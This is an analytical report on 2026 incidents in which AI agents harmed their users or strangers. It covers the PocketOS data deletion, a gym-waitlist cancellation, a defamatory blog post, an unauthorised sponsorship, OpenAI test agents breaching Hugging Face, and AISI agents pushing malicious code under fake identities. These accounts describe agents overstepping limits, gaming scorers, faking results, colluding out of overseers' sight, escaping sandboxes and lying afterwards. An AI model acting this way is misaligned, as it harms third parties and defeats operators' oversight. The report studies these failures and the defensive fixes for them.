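Amazon's later decisions lend some support to both sides. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which addresses poor access control whether or not AI is involved. In March 2026, however, Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the briefing note listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not fully established, among the contributing factors. The extra approval required for AI-assisted changes suggests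 that Amazon did not consider AI's involvement in its outages only a coincidence.

### Which change would have saved PocketOS

One way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. PocketOS is a better case for this test than Kiro because both the customer and the hosting company published details.

| Single change | Who could have made it | Effect |
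|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at the credential mismatch and asks | Anthropic or Cursor, through training and design | No deletion, if the agent does this every time |
| A person must approve destructive commands | Cursor or PocketOS | No deletion, if the person reads the request properly |
| The token is somewhere the agent cannot read | PocketOS | No deletion with that token |
| The token can change domains and do nothing else | Railway, by offering such tokens | Railway refuses the request |
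| Deletions take effect after 48 hours | Railway | The request succeeds, but PocketOS can undo it |
| Recent backups sit outside the volume | Railway or PocketOS | The request succeeds, but PocketOS loses only the changes since the last backup |

Any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. Both accounts of the Kiro outage therefore pass the test when applied to PocketOS, because the deletion would not have happened without both the agent's choice and the excessive permission that let it take effect. The test cannot show that either was the real cause or that either was irrelevant. It also does not settle who is liable for the loss.

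Amazon's stronger claim, that any tool or person could have caused the same accident, does not fit the PocketOS case well. The token had the same permissions before the agent found it, but nobody at PocketOS had used it to delete a database. An ordinary script runs the commands its author wrote and does not search unrelated files for another credential when it hits an obstacle. Abdelwahab similarly says that Railway's API served scripts well for years but now receives requests from agents whose actions are less closely tied to what people asked for.

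Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. This is misleading because PocketOS had made the token for another purpose and the agent took it from a file, so the agent had permission only in the technical sense.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect controls the whole account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, even a token limited to one environment would have had to work in the live environment, where it could presumably still have deleted the volume. PocketOS needed a token limited by type of operation, one of the things Crane asked for.

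Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Customers who deleted something on its website already had 48 hours to undo it, and after the accident Railway applied the same delay to deletions requested through the API. The delay protects customers who choose the wrong token, and it works equally well whether an agent or a person makes the mistake.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presented this as the agent admitting its failures "on the record". Another agent, asked to renumber pages, deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. It then produced a similar apology citing its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering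 pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

A confession like this can be reliable about what the agent did, but it is much less reliable about why. The model usually still has the text of the session, including the commands it issued, and anyone can check its answer against the logs. It writes its explanation afterwards, working largely from the same session text that an outsider could read, and that text may not contain the reason. A question from an upset user is likely to produce a plausible apology whatever led to the deletion.

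The PocketOS agent also confessed to breaking a rule whose wording did not cover what it had done. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive git commands. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted a volume through a request to Railway. The deletion still went against the spirit of the rule and plainly exceeded the agent's task. The confession cannot establish that the agent considered the rule and decided to ignore it, though a reader who takes it literally might conclude this.

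Replit's agent told Lemkin that no earlier version of the database still existed, which he was able to check and found to be false. The agent also said it had panicked when it saw empty query results. Nobody can verify that explanation, and the false claim about the backups leaves little reason to trust it.

Logs, and anything the model wrote before it acted, are better evidence than its confession. An investigator could also rerun the task many times from the same starting point with one detail changed, such as clearly labelling the volume as live. If the deletions stopped, the agent had probably mistaken live storage for test storage, which Anthropic would call an honest mistake. If they continued, the more serious problem would be the agent's readiness to use any credential it found. These problems have different remedies, and a confession that admits to everything does not help investigators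 choose between them.

### Instructions and missing permissions

An instruction in a prompt is text that the model processes along with everything else in the session. It makes a forbidden action less likely, but no software compares the action with the instruction before carrying it out unless someone has built a separate check. By contrast, the server that receives the request enforces permissions. It checks the credential and refuses the request if the permission is missing, regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

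Crane wrote that system prompts, the standing instructions a tool gives its model, are "advisory, not enforcing". Replit's agent had received eleven warnings. Crane also cites a Cursor user who told the agent in capitals not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Instructions also tend to cover only the dangers their author thought of, as the rule about git commands did. A token that can only change domains needs no list of forbidden actions, because the server rejects any other request.

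To keep an agent from using a permission, an organisation has to remove it from every credential the agent can reach, including old tokens in forgotten files, and not only from the agent's own account. In the PocketOS case, a credential mismatch blocked the agent, which got past it with somebody else's key. Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents also includes limits on access.

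Grigorev's agent, Claude, needed permission to delete to do its job. But he could have put the new website in a separate account, where that permission would not have covered the course platform. In an interview on Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued for boundaries like this over trying to block every dangerous command. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, so the agent saves him less time than it was meant to.

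Where an agent must be able to delete live data, the remaining protection is a copy it cannot reach. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club each believed they had recent backups, but these were no longer visible once the database was deleted. Both recovered because the hosting company held another copy they had not known about. Grigorev has since set up backups outside Terraform's control. An automated job also restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a query to check that it works.

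## Agents that harmed strangers while serving their users

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had chosen to use the agents that deleted their data, and both could ask their hosting companies for help. In three other cases from 2026, agents affected people who had not chosen to use them: a gym customer, a volunteer programmer and a Swiss businessman.

### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who works for a company that sells AI products, wanted an agent to book popular gym classes for him. He gave instructions over WhatsApp to OpenClaw, a free program that turns an AI model, in this case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, into a personal assistant. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the incident to 30 April 2026, but it became widely known only when the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported it on 10 August.

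The agent first found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It told him it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place as a test, so he was now third. Bird told it to undo this, but it could not.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's explanation of why it could not undo the removal. According to the agent, the booking system checked that people were acting for themselves when they tried to make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put them back, and the stranger could rejoin only at the end of the list.

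Accounts differ on whether Bird prompted the cancellation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after his request to move up, as does a BBC report republished in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the agent had cancelled the reservation before he asked for anything. Security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird was partly to blame because he had asked for something no legitimate feature could do. That is a fair criticism of the request, since moving to the front of a queue always pushes someone else back. But Bird had asked whether it was possible, and the agent could have just said no. He did not ask it to remove anyone in either version.

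The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) linked the incident to specification gaming, which means meeting a goal in a way the user did not intend. The term fits, because Bird did move up the list. But it defines the failure by what the user wanted, and the removed customer would have lost just as much if Bird had been pleased with the result.

Most of the published detail comes from Bird, whose job made many readers suspicious, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. He has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview. The booking software company neither confirmed nor denied his account, telling the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies "usually reject such kinds of behaviour". But the flaw is ordinary, and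 the agent's messages describe it in enough detail to make the story plausible.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code.

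The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but left the post online and kept submitting code to other projects.

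The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the owner said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments on GitHub and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that when the agent reported criticism, they replied only "you should act more professional".

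The owner also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to support free speech and not to "be an asshole". OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

GitHub's public record supports part of this account. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh also thinks the research and long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. But the record does not show what the owner typed, so the owner's statement is the only evidence for what the instructions were and for the claim not to have read the post. The agent published a matching copy of most of the personality file,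 but this is weak confirmation because the owner controlled the agent. Read literally, one sentence in the statement means that the owner told the agent what to say, presumably because a "not" is missing.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. These are only his estimates, but they imply a 25% chance that a person intended the harm, which would make it misuse. Even if the owner's account is true, the owner was careless, because an agent with a combative personality, its own blog and instructions not to ask before replying could publish an attack without further permission.

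The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked for it to be shut down, and its GitHub account went inactive. Meanwhile, the technology site Ars Technica had covered the dispute in an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Shambaugh writes that the site retracted the article and the reporter apologised. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

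### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent approached several people with links to the forum and began bargaining with a Swiss businessman. Before Heyneman woke up, it had committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The New York Times reported the case in March 2026, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses it to examine how courts might divide responsibility between users and developers.

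Heyneman bore the known financial cost, but the businessman had negotiated a deal that Heyneman had not approved and could not honour. Yao treats arranging access to Davos as authorised and the sponsorship as unauthorised, but concedes that the scope of such a request can be read both ways. Sponsorship is one way to get access to an event, and a human assistant might reasonably have looked into it, but would have told Heyneman the price before agreeing to it. The agent could have done the same by leaving a message for Heyneman to read in the morning.

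### Consent, notice and correction

A common safeguard is to make an agent ask its user before doing anything risky. This might have saved Heyneman his money, and Bird says he never intended to take anyone's place. But when an action benefits the user at somebody else's expense, the user has the most reason to approve it, so the safeguard depends on their goodwill towards people they may never meet. If the agent had asked and Bird had approved the cancellation, the stranger would still have lost a place that was not Bird's to give away.

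Strangers also may not find out what happened. Bird's agent knew the removed customer only as a string of letters and numbers, and nobody appears to have contacted that person, according to The Next Web. Bird had the agent write to the booking software company about the flaw, which could protect other customers. The customer who had been first in line could at most have noticed a missing place, and nothing would have suggested that an agent had taken it. Shambaugh learned of the attack because the agent posted a link to it where he would see it. If the agent had not posted the link, an employer searching for his name might have found the attack before he did.

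Someone who knows about the harm and wants to correct it may be unable to. Bird wanted to restore the customer's place but lacked the access. The gym or its software supplier could presumably have restored it, but only if somebody told them before the class. MJ Rathbun's owner could have taken the attack down but did not, while Shambaugh could only publish a reply. He spent hours on one that same day, and he doubts that most people would be as well prepared. In the Davos case, Heyneman told the other side that he could not pay, which left the businessman without the sponsorship the agent had promised.

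The most reliable protection for the gym customer would have been a booking system that let only a reservation's owner cancel it. This would work against any agent or person. ASD likewise told organisations that run online services to authenticate their users properly. The other two cases have no equivalent fix. A blog host cannot easily check whether a post is fair, and a mail server cannot check whether the sender approved a promise to pay. Someone offered a large sum by email can at least ask to speak to the person who would pay it.

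### Tracing an agent to its owner

Bird's name is public because he wrote about what his agent had done, and Heyneman's because his agent was negotiating on his behalf. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun is still anonymous. Shambaugh thought it impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent was running on, because anyone can install OpenClaw without registering. The owner had also given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

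Investigators can sometimes identify an agent's user from ordinary records. Bird's agent appears to have used his gym account, so the booking company could probably have identified him from its own logs. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, but argue that these methods are too slow for the number of incidents agents could cause. They proposed and tested planting a marker for the agent to read, then searching providers' logs for it.

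The simplest marker is a unique code. In the tests, a search found every code that reached the model. Some codes did not reach it because many agents strip or summarise a web page before passing it on. Codes in visible text and filenames survived this better than codes hidden in a page's metadata. An owner can avoid detection by having software reword everything the agent reads.

For such owners, Chocron and colleagues use features of meaning or style that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Each feature is common on its own, so the investigator secretly picks a combination, say five from a list of 30, and works those features into what the agent reads. The provider then searches sessions from the same few minutes for any that contain enough of the five. In the results below, the investigator planted five features, and a match required at least three in conversations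 and at least four in the other two settings.

| What the agent read | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If a provider had 100,000 conversations active in the search window, an error rate of 1.5% would flag about 1,500 unrelated ones. Planting nine features and requiring six for a match lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 conversations, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked ones. The search gives a person a list of candidates to review, which is not enough by itself to accuse anyone.

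An owner who knows the full list of features, but not which ones the investigator picked, could try to evade detection by discarding everything that contains enough of them. In the stricter conversation test, this meant discarding 84% of unmarked conversations, which would make the agent nearly useless for talking to people.

The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, and no provider searched its live logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to detect. The results for unique codes matter most for harm without misuse, because an owner who does not know the agent has harmed anyone has no reason to hide it.

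The method would have suited MJ Rathbun, an agent that checked GitHub for replies on a schedule. A code in a reply would probably have reached whichever model the agent was using, and investigators could then have asked each provider to look for it. But the method requires the agent to read something new after the harm comes to light, so it would fail with an agent that removes a stranger from a list and never returns.

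### Registration and privacy

Registration would identify owners before anything goes wrong. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. A World Economic Forum article, cited in PYMNTS's *Enterprise AI Gets Real as Davos 2026 Focuses on Agents* (2026), calls for "bulletproof KYC" behind agents. KYC, or "know your customer", refers to the identity checks banks run on new clients.

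Chocron and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid "universal pre-registration or continuous identity exposure". They do not develop their objection to these measures, but it is serious. If every agent announced its owner to each site it visited, a clinic or a rival company would learn who was looking at its pages, even though most of those owners had harmed nobody. An agent could instead carry an identifier, like a number plate, that only an authorised body could match to a name. Sites would learn less, but somebody would still hold a register of everyone who uses an agent. Owners who wanted to hide could run unregistered agents on their own machines, so registration would work best on people who are already fairly easy to find.

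Tracing after the event also intrudes on privacy, because providers must keep records of what their customers' agents read, and each search scans the sessions of people unconnected to the incident. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the provider, so the investigator does not see those sessions, and they want someone to review a match before anyone acts on it. Exposing the right person can also do harm. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's owner but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

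## OpenAI's test agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research model that the company never planned to release. The research model drove most of the intrusion.

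### The missed warnings

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traced the behaviour back to May. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. A person would probably have reported the problem, but the agent tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through an internal service.

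Other agents did reach the internet later that month. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. In late May an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages, but the agents kept using their message board until early July.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the internal service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need stopping. The agents kept their access for another week and used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used to gain those rights. Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message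 board or understand its significance.

OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June but judged that the test could continue, whereas staff at Knight Capital generally did not read the emails that might have warned them. In a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though in the report itself it wrote only that they "could have".

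### What the agents reached

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to get deeper into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and copied four private code repositories.

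The damage to Hugging Face's customers was much narrower. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, and read some technical records of searches. They copied some private data into public datasets. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. In its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and said it had checked that its published software was clean.

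The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to a July update to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). They used two accounts to relay traffic or store files and only read data in the other two. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

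### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort security alerts, and it had shut the agents out by 13 July. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. It reported the incident to the police and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was responsible or that the attack came from a developer's own test, and it suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one.

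OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's own security tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the company. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

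In that disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is generous to OpenAI, because its alert concerned activity in its own network, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

### What the agents were looking for

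Both companies first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later complicated this account. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Two work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

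They found that within hours of setting up their message board in July, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

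OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got the flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to several causes that reinforced one another. One is reward hacking. Models in training are rewarded for completing tasks, but the scoring does not always detect cheating. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to get the original and copied it. The question of whether this was allowed came up briefly in its written reasoning, but it went ahead and received a high reward. Rewarding such behaviour makes a model more likely to repeat it.

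Another cause was impossible tasks, which OpenAI had either created by accident or taken from others without knowing they were impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Models may have solved some of those in other ways, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, and this could explain why the estimate is higher than 22%.

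The third cause was persistence. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time and to collaborate with other agents. The more reasoning an agent did on a task, the more likely it was to join the message board. There it found suggestions and requests from other agents and often adopted their goals.

In the spreadsheet task of 8 May, the agent could not succeed by legitimate means and had no "safe exit", as OpenAI calls it, so it kept trying things until it tried to break out. That attempt failed, so it does not by itself show that training rewarded breaking out. In other cases, training did reward it. For example, one agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received its reward.

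This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI searched its training records afterwards and found that probing of forbidden systems had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. Such an increase would be expected if rewards had taught the behaviour, but it does not show how much they contributed. A better test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not check this part of the account because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the model's training. In August, Willison also argued that the behaviour's origin in training was probably the main explanation for what went wrong.

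The research model's training cannot fully explain the intrusion, because about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Whether this was harm without misuse

OpenAI told its models to hack, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. But each task concerned one vulnerability in one program, and Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly prohibited other methods. The models therefore overstepped their instructions, and because OpenAI did not want the intrusion, it was not misuse.

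The agents' written reasoning supports this. One agent preparing to run commands at Hugging Face wrote that the task covered the test program and "not external HF", and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this message as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, except that another of OpenAI's agents wrote the message and no person planted it.

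Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. But of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and about 700 took part in the attack. Those that found the message board were often already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure does not describe OpenAI's agents in general.

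The test conditions clearly contributed. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the agents' tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. But the agent that tried to break out on 8 May was only filling in a spreadsheet, so this kind of behaviour can occur without an instruction to hack.

OpenAI was careless, especially after 5 July. By then it knew that agents taking this test had seized control of one of its own services. It restarted the test two days later but did not monitor the models' written reasoning, although it already did so for much of its other work. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about and had no sign yet that Hugging Face was in danger, so its case differs from that of an owner who knows an agent is harming someone and leaves it running.

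Schneier, a security expert, asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris. The comparison is imperfect because Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline.

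### The case against calling the agents "rogue"

Much of the early coverage said the agents had gone rogue, and Newport collected examples. Several experts objected to that description. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*) that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". In Live Science (*No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*), Oli Buckley, also a cybersecurity professor, compared the agent to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs out through an open gate. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

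These critics are right that there is no evidence of malice, or of a plan unconnected to the test. Calling the models "rogue" can also flatter OpenAI. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, argues that the company encouraged the idea of rogue models, as if it had created a superpower. Buckley likewise advised readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. The word also draws attention away from the people who set up the test and let it continue after the alert.

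However, some of the objections were made before the agents' reasoning became public and now look too lenient. Fortune suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but the transcripts show agents discussing at length how to cheat without the scorer noticing. Woodward's description is also hard to defend, because the instructions prohibited what the agents did. Buckley's comparison to a dog that wants the ball for itself fits less well with the agents that deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, though many of those agents had concluded that they would be disqualified anyway.

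At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both findings can be true if the scorers and monitors use a different record from the transcripts, but OpenAI does not say whether they do.

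This matters for other investigations because logs are normally the best check on what an agent says it did. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the "didn't go rogue" framing deeply misleading, though he accepts that the agents kept the objective they were given. Hobbhahn's narrow definition fits the evidence, but most people who read "rogue" in a headline will not know that this is the intended meaning. "Overstepping" describes the same behaviour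 without suggesting a rebellion.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and had blocked it completely by the next day. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller tests.

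OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so that estimate benefits from hindsight.

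On 27 June, staff received an alert and let the test continue, so more alerts would not have helped. Under a new rule, staff must pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of the activity coming to light, so the whole process should take about an hour. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers, so a pause after an hour would have been early enough to prevent much of the intrusion.

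OpenAI is also adding a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended, to its incident plan. The framework will:

- define which kinds of behaviour staff must report, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised communication between agents;
- set the response for each level of severity;
- name the teams that must take part;
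- specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

Under such rules, the team that saw the agents' messages in May should have had to tell the people responsible for security. But the framework is mainly internal. It covers notifying affected outsiders only "where appropriate", and OpenAI decides when that is.

OpenAI based its changes to containment on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. Riskier work must run on isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the open internet. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, had told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world completely. In training, OpenAI is expanding scoring that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, as the agent with the spreadsheet should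 have done.

Several of these measures were unfinished when OpenAI described them in late August. It was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. It was letting some research resume slowly under the new controls, while other work needed further upgrades first.

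## How often and why agents overstep their task

In July 2026, the month of the intrusion at Hugging Face, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing also acted against people outside their test. AISI is a British government research organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do, including how well they attack computer systems. It found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone. The incident is one of the most informative cases of overstepping because AISI published how many runs stayed within bounds and later replayed the worst one with details changed.

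### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, nearly all by Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations.

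| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, searched there for related projects and chose one whose maintainer had no connection to the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called this an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never accepted the change.

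AISI noticed the out-of-scope activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the malicious submission and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

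AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI wrote that these configurations were not commercially available. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited customers also get Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

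Mistaken instructions contributed in some runs, where AISI had accidentally put the network that the agent needed for the intended solution off-limits. The error affected 10 of Mythos 5's runs, and the agent tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them, XenoSpectrum reports. OpenAI also listed impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face intrusion. However, AISI found that in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

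AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone either. AISI explained that it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight less serious runs. AISI had reported that no agent attacked its systems or tried to break out of the sandbox. Both accounts can be true if that computer was part of the sandbox.

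### Replaying the worst run

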